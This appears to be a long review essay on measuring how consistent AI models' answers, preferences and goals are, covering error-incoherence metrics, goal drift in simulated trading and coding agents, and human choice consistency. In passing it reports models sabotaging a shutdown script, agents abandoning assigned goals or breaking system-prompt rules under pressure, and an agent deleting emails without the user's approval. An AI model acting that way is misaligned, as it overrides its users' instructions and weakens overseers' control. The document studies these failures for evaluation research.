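A model can also change its answer when nothing in the question changes. If the question has a right answer, we can split the model's error into a part that comes from this variation between runs and a part that comes from mistakes it repeats every time. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variation "error-incoherence". They found that this share sometimes grows with model size, which seems to conflict with the falling cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported, so we need to be exact about what the share measures.

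### Bias, variance and accuracy

The measure uses a standard result in statistics, which splits the error on each question into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions,

Error-incoherence = (variance summed over all questions) / (error summed over all questions)

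The score is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes in every run, and 1 if its average answers are all correct and every error is a departure from those averages.

Statisticians usually estimate variance by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and took at least 30 answers per question. For MMLU and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they put ten different selections of example questions before the real one and took three answers with each. Some of the variance on those tests may therefore be a failure of invariance, in which irrelevant examples change the answer.

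The numbers depend on how we score an error. Brier scoring treats each answer as a list of probabilities and adds up the squared distances from the right list. Take a question with two options, where the first is right. A right answer is (1, 0) and has an error of 0, while a wrong answer is (0, 1) and has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. If the model is right with probability *a*, its average answer is (*a*, 1 − *a*), and

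Error = 2(1 − *a*)

Bias² = (1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)² = 2(1 − *a*)²

Variance = 2(1 − *a*) − 2(1 − *a*)² = 2*a*(1 − *a*)

Dividing variance by error leaves *a*. On a single two-option question, error-incoherence is the same number as accuracy.

| Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
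| 99% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

The variance column also shows the chance that two runs give different answers. Two runs of the 99% model disagree only 2% of the time, compared with 48% for the 60% model, yet the 99% model scores as more incoherent.

The same relation holds in the team's coding experiments, which use the SWE-bench benchmark. Models fix problems in real software, and unit tests (small automatic checks) show whether the fixes work. If a model passes a test in a proportion *y* of runs, the error on that test is 1 − *y*, the variance is *y*(1 − *y*), and the share is again *y*.

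### Adding up many questions

For a set of two-option questions, the score is the model's average accuracy, with each question weighted by how often the model gets it wrong, so questions it always gets right have no weight. A gain in accuracy can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on which errors disappear.

Suppose a weak model always gets one question wrong and answers another correctly 80% of the time. A strong model always gets the first right and answers the second correctly 90% of the time. The share of error that comes from variance rises from 13% for the weak model to 90% for the strong one, even though the strong model's answers never vary on the first question and vary less than the weak model's on the second.

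Now suppose a weak model answers ten questions correctly 90% of the time and always gets an eleventh wrong. A stronger model always answers the ten correctly but also always gets the eleventh wrong. This time the score falls from 45% to 0, because only a fixed mistake is left.

Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer key contains no errors, so some of the bias they measure may come from the key rather than the model. If the key is wrong about a question and a model always answers it correctly, the formula counts that as pure bias. This would matter most on easy questions, where a strong model makes few real errors.

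### Longer reasoning

The commercial models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all more than a year old now. The team also tested the open-weight Qwen3 family. They used GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

For each model, the researchers sorted the questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and computed the share of error that came from variance in each group. On GPQA, SWE-bench and the AI-risk questions, this share was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. The researchers describe the result as consistent across all their tasks, but they left out sets of multiple-choice AI-risk questions that showed no noticeable trend. When they removed the answer options from the AI-risk questions, they had no right answer to measure bias against, so they measured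 only how much the meaning of the answers varied. This variation also generally increased with reasoning length.

Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. On a single question, lower accuracy would mean a lower share, so lower accuracy alone does not explain why the share rises with reasoning length. The share would rise if models guessed more on questions they find hard. A model that always answers nine of ten easy questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth has a share of 0, while a model that guesses on ten hard two-option questions has a share of 50%. Such guessing may largely explain the finding, which would make it useful but not very surprising.

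To separate length from difficulty, the team split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-bench, while accuracy was about the same. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, suggests that this trend may come from the questions rather than the models. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can support more.

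One of the team's own results fits this explanation. Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same share at each reasoning length, and nearly the same rise. But on SWE-bench, o3-mini's share started lower than o4-mini's and rose more steeply, so the share also depends somewhat on the model. The correlation holds under either explanation, which is enough for someone who only wants to know when to expect inconsistent errors.

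A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the share of errors that comes from variance for every model except Sonnet 4. This differs from the effect seen when models happened to reason longer. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct mistakes, but the companies have not published how their budgets work.

Averaging several answers lowers the share more predictably. With *E* answers in each average, variance falls to 1/*E* of its original size and bias does not change. In the 90% row of the table above, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the share from 90% to 50%. The team found this pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, using averages of up to 32 answers. They note that averaging is seldom practical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually can't undo its actions and start again.

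### Larger models

The effect of scale depends on the experiment. For the Qwen3 models, the team divided MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, the share of errors that came from variance fell as models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the paper calls this trend noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance.

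The pattern on the hardest questions was similar for GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on MMLU. Grouping questions by how long the largest model reasons may also affect the comparison, because the hardest group may contain the questions on which that particular model's answers vary most. Smaller models find many, but not all, of the same questions hard.

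Two other experiments gave clearer trends, but they measured something else. In one, the team trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. These models ran at temperature 0, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at the same problem.

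The other was a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behaviour fits a consistent set of goals. The second group tended to give lower rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent. The second group's rankings are impressions of how unified an entity's goals are, and they have no direct connection to the variance of errors on a test.

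### Why one-letter answers push the score towards 1

For most of the multiple-choice results, the team replaced Brier scoring with Kullback–Leibler (KL) scoring, which defines the error as minus the logarithm of the probability that an answer gives to the right option. A one-letter answer gives probability 1 to one option and 0 to the rest. Because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, the team replaced each 0 with about 10⁻¹². A wrong letter then has an error of about 27.6, and a right one almost 0.

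KL scoring also uses a different average. It averages the logarithm of each option's probability, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer eight times out of nine and answer B once. The mean logarithm is −27.6/9, or −3.1, for the right answer and −24.6 for B. After rescaling, B has a probability of less than one in a billion. This average answer is almost perfect, so bias is almost 0 and almost all of the error counts as variance.

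Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that this happens whenever a model's most common answer is right, however rarely it gives any other. Let *p*ᵣ be the proportion of runs with the right answer and *p*ₘ the proportion with the most common answer. For one-letter answers,

Error ≈ 27.6 × (1 − *p*ᵣ)

Bias² ≈ 27.6 × (*p*ₘ − *p*ᵣ)

Variance ≈ 27.6 × (1 − *p*ₘ)

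If the most common answer is right, the two proportions are equal and bias is zero. Graham and colleagues constructed several sets of nine answers and scored them with the original team's code to get the KL column below. The last two columns follow from Brier scoring, where variance is still the chance that two runs disagree.

| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, KL | Error-incoherence, Brier | Chance that two runs disagree |
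|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 | 67% |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent but have very different scores, because only one of them is usually right. The model in the last row spreads its answers evenly and still scores lower than the one in the first row. Brier scoring makes the scores less extreme but does not remove the problem.

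Over a set of questions, the KL score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Graham and colleagues argue that improving accuracy alone can therefore produce the reported trend with scale. To check, they went back to the original answers of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models and applied four other measures:

- **Entropy:** how evenly the model's answers spread over the options
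- **Self-disagreement:** how often two runs give different answers
- **Flip rate:** how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- **Lapse rate:** how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of them. The four measures also fell on GPQA, on the hardest fifth and on the full set.

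The two trends are compatible because the flip rate is the numerator of the KL ratio. It can fall while the ratio rises if wrong answers decline even faster. Larger models were more consistent from run to run, but a larger share of their remaining errors on hard questions came from inconsistency. Either the flip rate or self-disagreement is suitable for judging whether a model will give the same answer twice. Comparing models only on questions they answer equally accurately would also remove much of the difficulty.

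The reanalysis applies most directly to these open-weight models, which answered with a single letter. The commercial models gave a probability for each option, which can change the score a great deal. If a model is 70% sure of the right answer and reports 70% every time, its variance is 0 and all its error counts as bias. If it expresses the same uncertainty by picking the right letter in 70% of runs, all its error counts as variance under KL scoring. Hägele and colleagues tried both formats with the commercial models and report similar trends, but the levels are hard to compare across formats.

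### The dispute on LessWrong

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objects to the name of the measure and to the conclusions about AI risk. Hägele and colleagues, whose research came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, had associated high variance with industrial accidents and high bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9% of its error comes from variance, but he thinks it could still consistently pursue goals that conflict with his interests. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0.

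He also considers the results on scale weaker than the paper suggests. In the Gemma 3 models, the share fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth, and he thinks the rises in Qwen3 look like noise. He points out that the small models that imitated an algorithm had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing some other goal.

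One of the paper's authors replied in the comments and accepted part of this criticism. The author proposed the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency" and listed other properties that the team did not study, including how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single run are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. A later post, *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures*, also attributes much of the dispute to the several meanings of "coherence".

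Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post to use the term "error incoherence" and to describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They explain that they mainly care about what errors look like, not how often they occur, and that a ratio lets them study the two separately.

This answers the complaint that a nearly perfect model can score close to 1, since the ratio was never meant to show how often a model fails. But it does not fully justify using the ratio to describe the kind of error. Suppose an agent does what its user wants in eight runs out of nine and takes the same harmful action in the ninth. Its failures are always identical, yet its KL score is 1.000 (first row of the table above). A stable wrong goal produces a low score only if the agent pursues it in most runs. To distinguish accidents from a stable goal that the agent pursues only occasionally,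 researchers would have to compare the failures with each other.

A commenter added that acting at random is sometimes best. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who wants to be unpredictable should choose each move a third of the time, so good play varies from game to game. This point does not affect the multiple-choice results, where each question has one right answer, but it would matter if researchers extended the measure to negotiation, games or creative writing.

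Another commenter defended the research as evidence, though extremely weak, about whether advanced AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, so frequent inconsistent failures are slight evidence that a system isn't doing this. That seems fair, as long as the failures also differ from each other.

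### Counting contradictions instead

Graham and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on a right answer. They argue that a model may vary its answers without being at fault, either because the question is ambiguous and the model interprets it differently on different runs, or because the model is indifferent between the answers. As an example of ambiguity, they cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks. This resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority.

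They therefore wrote 175 short questions that should have only one reasonable interpretation and not leave the model indifferent between answers. Some are about high-stakes advice, such as whether someone can drive home after four beers, and others are about honesty, AI safety or the model itself. The model can answer in its own words, and refusing every time counts as a single position.

The team asked each question 20 times. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p*ₖ is the proportion of answers in group *k*, the score for the question is the entropy

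H = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

H is 0 when all 20 answers are compatible. It is 0.20 when one answer contradicts the other 19, and 0.69 when the answers split evenly between two positions. (The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.)

The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged about 0.06. A model would get this score if its 20 answers split 19 to 1 on three questions in ten and were all compatible on the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions.

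Scores were higher for narrow finetunes, which are models given further training on one limited kind of data. Researchers use them to study how misaligned behaviour arises. The team tested versions of GPT-4.1, including one trained to write insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times, while the insecure-code version gave five incompatible identities. That version's average score was 0.89, and the finetunes scored 0.10 to 0.85 higher than the ordinary models.

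Loss of ability explains at most part of this. The insecure-code version's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78%, but a version trained on answers that together match Adolf Hitler's biography kept its accuracy and still contradicted itself. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked about their own identity as when they asked about the model's. Adding reasoning to the training answers reduced the contradictions but didn't eliminate them. For two finetunes on politically slanted economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data returned the scores to normal, though the team ran few such trials.

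The team also asked 20 factual questions neutrally and with two irrelevant cues, such as praise or blame for the model. The ordinary models stayed below 0.08. When models did vary, most of the variation was between repeated answers to the same version of a question rather than between versions.

The sorting seems fairly reliable. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the first judge in 92% of cases on whether a set contained one position or several, and the first judge sorted all 87 artificial sets correctly. The choice of questions is more open to dispute. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut question largely matches what developers train commercial models to answer, which could favour those models over the finetunes.

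A low score also does not mean the answers are good, since a model that always told the drinker to drive home would score 0. Because the ordinary models already score close to 0, the test is better at detecting serious contradictions than at ranking capable models. Harder questions would spread the scores out, but they would also give a model more legitimate reasons to vary its answers between runs.

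## Whether goals stay stable over time

A model that gives compatible answers in 20 separate runs may answer differently after hours of work, or stop pursuing the goal its user set. Researchers use "stability" to mean at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

| Kind of stability | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The same ranking when asked again | Repeat the questions in a new conversation |
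| The same ranking deep in a long context | Ask the questions partway through a long conversation about something else |
| Continued pursuit of an assigned goal | Give an agent a goal and record what it does over a long task |
| The same values across tasks | Build the same choice into different tasks, such as a news article and a school essay |

The simplest way to test whether a model's goals are stable is to ask it the same questions again later. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) repeated some of its questions after three to four weeks and counted matching choices. The delay should not matter, because a model's weights stay fixed between conversations. Unless the company has updated the model or its software, a mismatch reflects the same variation between runs that an experimenter would find by repeating the questions within an hour.

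### An orderly ranking that changes

Suppose an agent manages a fund and ranks a solar firm above a railway and the railway above an oil company. It keeps this ranking for nine quarters and reverses it in the tenth. Within each quarter, its choices are fully decisive and contain no cycle, so it gets perfect scores on both measures whenever an experimenter tests it.

If the experimenter pools the answers from all ten quarters and draws each choice from a random quarter, the higher option in the original ranking wins 90% of the time. The cycle rate is then 9%, the same as for a chooser that follows one fixed ranking 90% of the time. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to keep the answers in chronological order, because the fund manager's reversals all fall in the last quarter, while the noisy chooser's are scattered.

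A changing ranking can also cost the agent money even if no single quarter contains a cycle. If the agent pays 1 coin to swap solar shares for oil shares in the tenth quarter, and its ranking reverses in the eleventh, it will pay another coin to swap back.

If the agent's instructions were to cut emissions, the reversal is also goal drift, which is when an agent departs from its original goal over a long task.

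### Emissions against profits

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran what they call the first comprehensive evaluation of goal drift over long periods. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, set the agent's goal as either minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held or maximizing profits. A different group of stocks suited each goal, so money spent on one goal was unavailable for the other.

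In one experiment, the agents traded for 30 quarters while messages pushed them towards the other goal. Stakeholders complained by email, news articles praised competitors, and colleagues sent distracting technical questions. Once an agent had drifted, it also saw articles praising its new strategy. None of the messages directly told the agents to change their goal.

To score drift, the team compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal. Then

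Drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if the result is negative

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. The team set negative differences to 0 before averaging over 20 pairs of runs, so noise alone can produce a positive score. An agent whose share was 0.1 above the baseline in half its runs and 0.1 below it in the other half would score 0.05, even though its average share had not changed. This matters little for large scores, but small ones should be interpreted with some caution.

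All four models drifted when the goal was stated plainly. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make profits. The gap could reflect the models' own preferences, or the messages in favour of the environment may have been more persuasive. Emails that appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest were more persuasive than blunt demands.

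With profits as the goal, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most, scoring above 0.9. A firmer prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift in every model, especially these two. A comparison of models under just one prompt could therefore reflect the prompt as much as the models.

In a second experiment, the agents had to pursue profits until the fund reached a set size, then return to cutting emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. The team used the firm prompt throughout and added a score for drift through inaction, based on how much of the final portfolio was still in high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0 for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, and it kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens in the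 hardest setting. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought the right stocks but often failed to sell the wrong ones.

### Copying earlier behaviour

Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, possibly because the instructions were further back in the conversation. To test this, the team replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

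Another possible explanation for drift is that the agent copies the pattern of its own earlier actions. To test this, the team kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random replies, especially in the models that had originally drifted most. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The result is also hard to interpret because an agent that copies random strings makes no trades and gets the maximum drift score, even though it hasn't adopted another goal.

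The team also had the strongest and weakest models continue each other's transcripts. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own, and Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either, but they suggested a more targeted experiment.

### Drift that passes from one model to another

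In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, all from 2025, and included GPT-4o mini for comparison. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters.

The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, and they had the whole transcript in their context. Qwen3 235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered within the ten quarters allowed. When the transcript included a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had.

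The drift scores in the two studies are not on the same scale. Menon and colleagues calculated

Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

An agent with 60% of its budget in suitable stocks and 40% in unsuitable ones scores 0.4 on this measure. Under the earlier formula, it would score 0.2 if its baseline share in suitable stocks were 80%.

Some of the inherited drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered reliably only when the system prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Under the vaguer prompt, leaving those stocks alone was more a mistake about what the goal required than an abandonment of the goal.

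The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift. The team suggests this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. All the pressure tests in the trading simulation started from one GPT-4o mini transcript, so other transcripts might give different results. Even so, some models that resisted direct pressure still followed a bad example, which matters wherever one agent takes over another's work.

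### Steady answers and unsteady conduct

Mazeika and colleagues had found much smaller shifts in preferences when they put their questions inside software engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the resulting utilities correlated highly with those from questions asked alone. The team also tracked the utilities of seven options at ten checkpoints as the log grew longer. For GPT-4o mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these are changes per checkpoint, the steepest amounts to a change of about 0.6 over the whole log, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3.

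Yet GPT-4o mini drifted more than any other model when the trading simulation required a change of goal. These results are compatible because the tests require different things. The emails contained arguments for a different investment strategy, but the software logs gave no reason to change an answer about saving a child. A trading agent also has to remember its goal, recognize that the profit phase is over and sell what it holds, while a forced choice takes only one letter. The models that Menon and colleagues tested often named the right goal but still failed to act on it.

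Agents' reports about their goals are therefore an uncertain guide to their behavior. In the original experiment, models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often, so the reports carried some information. But a researcher relying on them would have missed much of the inherited drift.

A long context can also change how a model answers without changing what it would choose. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real coding session at several points and asked each copy unrelated questions. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. A model asked for its favourite programming language might say it had no preferences after the filler but pick Python after the coding session. On a 0-to-3 scale of how closely answers kept to the usual assistant style, 17 of 23 models dropped by at least 0.30. The shift often appeared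 early and did not grow steadily.

This measures style, not rankings, but it could affect preference tests that include a neutral option. A model that chooses "No preference" in a fresh conversation might choose one of the other options after a day of coding, and a researcher could mistake the change for a new value.

An agent's steady preferences can also pull it away from an assigned goal, which is another reason its conduct may not match its rankings. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and then 12 programming requests. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. When the rule was to put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking it to breaking it in every run by the ninth request. Across the experiments, agents broke rules that opposed security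 or privacy much more readily than rules that supported them.

A stable preference for security in GPT-5 mini would explain the drift. The model could then score as perfectly stable on a test of its ranking but completely unstable on a test of its obedience. The pattern isn't universal, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy in response to complaints in comments that anonymizing data reduced accuracy. Some of the rule-breaking that occurred without any pressure may also have been unintentional, because a judge model that looked for deliberate violations found none there.

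### The same choice in different tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that text unrelated to the question tests only one kind of context. They had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and with no writing task. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in different regions, sums of money and the shutdown of an AI. The team asked about every pair 20 times in each setting and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers.

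The overall order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Most shifts were only a few places, so the correlation stayed high.

| Model | Outcomes with a significant change of rank | Average shift between two settings (places) | Spread of exchange rates (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
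| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 2.7 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2.6 | 3.68× |

Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude as the most sensitive to context and the small Llama model as the least. The average shifts don't support that ranking, because the small Llama's outcomes moved about as far as Claude's. Fewer of the small Llama's shifts were statistically significant, but noisier answers would also reduce the number of significant shifts.

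The last column compares exchange rates, which the team calculated by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" fixed at 0. A spread of 3.68 means that, for the median pair, the highest of the five rates was 3.68 times the lowest. The average spread over all five models was 2.47. But ratios magnify small changes in utility. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, and each moves by 0.2 in opposite directions, the rate can fall to 1.5 (1.8/1.2) or rise to 2.75 (2.2/0.8), a spread of 1.83. Noise also widens the spread, because the spread uses only the highest and lowest of the five rates.

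Noise is unlikely to explain all of the variation. In a related test, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rephrasing the question and 5% for changing the temperature.

It is less clear that the models' values changed. A model writing a Reddit post for a user may choose what the post's readers would like, as a person writing for a client might. The team did not try to separate a change of preference from a guess about what the user expects. Different tasks also bring up different values. According to *Values in the Wild* (2025), Claude stressed healthy boundaries in relationship advice and human agency in discussions of AI ethics. It could do this without changing how it ranks the two.

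The findings still limit what we can conclude from a single ranking. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing an AI's self-modification ranked above preventing one death for people in six of seven world regions. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other settings. A developer who tested only the bare question would have missed this.

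### When an agent should change course

Users would want some changes in a system's choices or goals. If an AI fund manager with an environmental goal learns that a solar firm has been hiding its emissions, it should sell the shares. Its ranking of firms changes, but its goal does not. If the client then asks it to pursue profits instead, its goal should change too. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that the line between acceptable adaptation and drift is blurred and that evaluators have no agreed criterion for drawing it.

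In one of the hard cases in Saebo and colleagues' experiment, the system prompt said the data sharing was authorized, but a comment, one of the strongest they used, said that auditors had found a critical privacy problem and that raw user data was banned immediately. A careful engineer would probably stop and ask which was right. The scoring leaves refusals out, so an agent gets no credit for stopping.

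An experimenter can address part of the problem by testing both whether an agent keeps its goal when nobody with authority has changed it and whether it switches when somebody has. Menon and colleagues tested switching by rewriting the system prompt after 15 quarters. Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

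Qwen3 had also continued GPT-4o mini's drift. In one test it abandoned the goal in its instructions, and in the other it kept pursuing a goal that was no longer in its instructions. Copying the behaviour already in the transcript would explain both results. A study that counted only departures from the original goal would have classified the first as drift and the second as stability.

### Finishing long tasks

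People sometimes treat the length of task a model can finish as a sign that its goals are stable. A common measure of this length is the 50% time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes half the time. Menon and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The time horizon measures success, so it can grow while goal stability stays the same. Suppose an agent always pursues the same goal but has a 1% chance, in each minute of work, of making a mistake that makes the task fail. It will finish a 69-minute task about half the time. If that chance falls to 0.5%, its time horizon doubles to about 138 minutes.

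Failure on long tasks is equally ambiguous evidence of goal drift. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model completed more than 10%. Goal drift could cause that decline, but so could mistakes that accumulate while the goal stays the same.

Success on a long task is some evidence of stability, because an agent that forgot its goal in the first hour would seldom finish. But it may be weak evidence of how an agent behaves under pressure from a competing goal, and an agent can finish a task after losing a condition the user attached to it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It obeyed until software shortened the conversation to a summary that left out the instruction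 to wait. When the user asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. A test that counted only deleted spam would have recorded this as a success. On one set of coding tasks, summaries kept such conditions at most 28.6% of the time.

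## How consistent human choices are

A model's cycle rate of 9% or CCEI of 0.95 is hard to judge without knowing how people score. Researchers have studied the consistency of human choices for more than 70 years, mostly by asking people to choose between small gambles for money.

### Asking people the same thing again

In the 1990s, economists including John Hey and Chris Orme showed that people often reverse their choices when asked the same question again. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) asked 166 people to choose one gamble from each of 50 pairs, four times per pair. A computer then picked one of each person's 200 choices and played it for real money. Three of the pairs contained an obviously better gamble, and the team excluded 11 people who did not reliably choose it.

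On the other 47 pairs, two answers to the same question matched 80.7% of the time. In 2001, Hey found a match rate of 89.8%, using a larger version of the same set of gambles and comparing only neighbouring rounds. Spicer and colleagues also repeated some rounds in the same order to see whether the preceding questions made people change their answers. Keeping the order the same made no difference, which suggests that most of the inconsistency comes from the person.

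We can convert these reversal rates into cycle rates. Someone who follows a fixed ranking with probability *q* on every pair has a cycle rate of *q*(1 − *q*) and a reversal rate of 2*q*(1 − *q*), so the cycle rate is half the reversal rate. Reversing 19.3% of choices implies a *q* of about 89% and a cycle rate of 9.7%. Hey's figure implies a cycle rate of 5.1%. These are rough estimates, because people choose less consistently on some pairs than on others.

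### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to show that some human preferences really are cyclic. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24 while the prize shrank. He expected people to overlook the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and take the better chance. Someone who chooses this way prefers each gamble to the next, and the last to the first.

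Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight whose early answers fitted this pattern. He then asked them about each of the ten pairs 20 times, and counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it more than half the time. By this rule, five of the eight had significantly intransitive preferences. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in his statistical test. Under their corrected test, only one person's preferences were significantly intransitive.

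Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to the majority rule because majorities can form a cycle even when every ranking counted is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Suppose three travellers rank three cities as follows.

| Choice | First traveller (Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam) | Second traveller (Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff) | Third traveller (Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok) | Majority |
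|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff or Bangkok | Cardiff | Bangkok | Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Bangkok or Amsterdam | Bangkok | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Bangkok |
| Amsterdam or Cardiff | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Amsterdam | Amsterdam |

No traveller has cyclic preferences, but a majority prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If an experimenter picked a traveller at random for each question, the cycle rate would be (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or 33%, which is higher than the 25% expected from coin flips. If the same traveller answered all three questions, the rate would be 0.

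One person can produce the same pattern over time. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an academic adviser who, given two places to meet her student, always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in three different buildings each week, so her ranking of the meeting places changes from day to day. Over a whole term, her majority choices between pairs of places form a cycle, even though she always follows the same rule.

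### Testing for a changing ranking

A chooser whose ranking changes but is always transitive has to satisfy a condition called the triangle inequality. If p(*xy*) is the probability of choosing *x* over *y*, then for any three options

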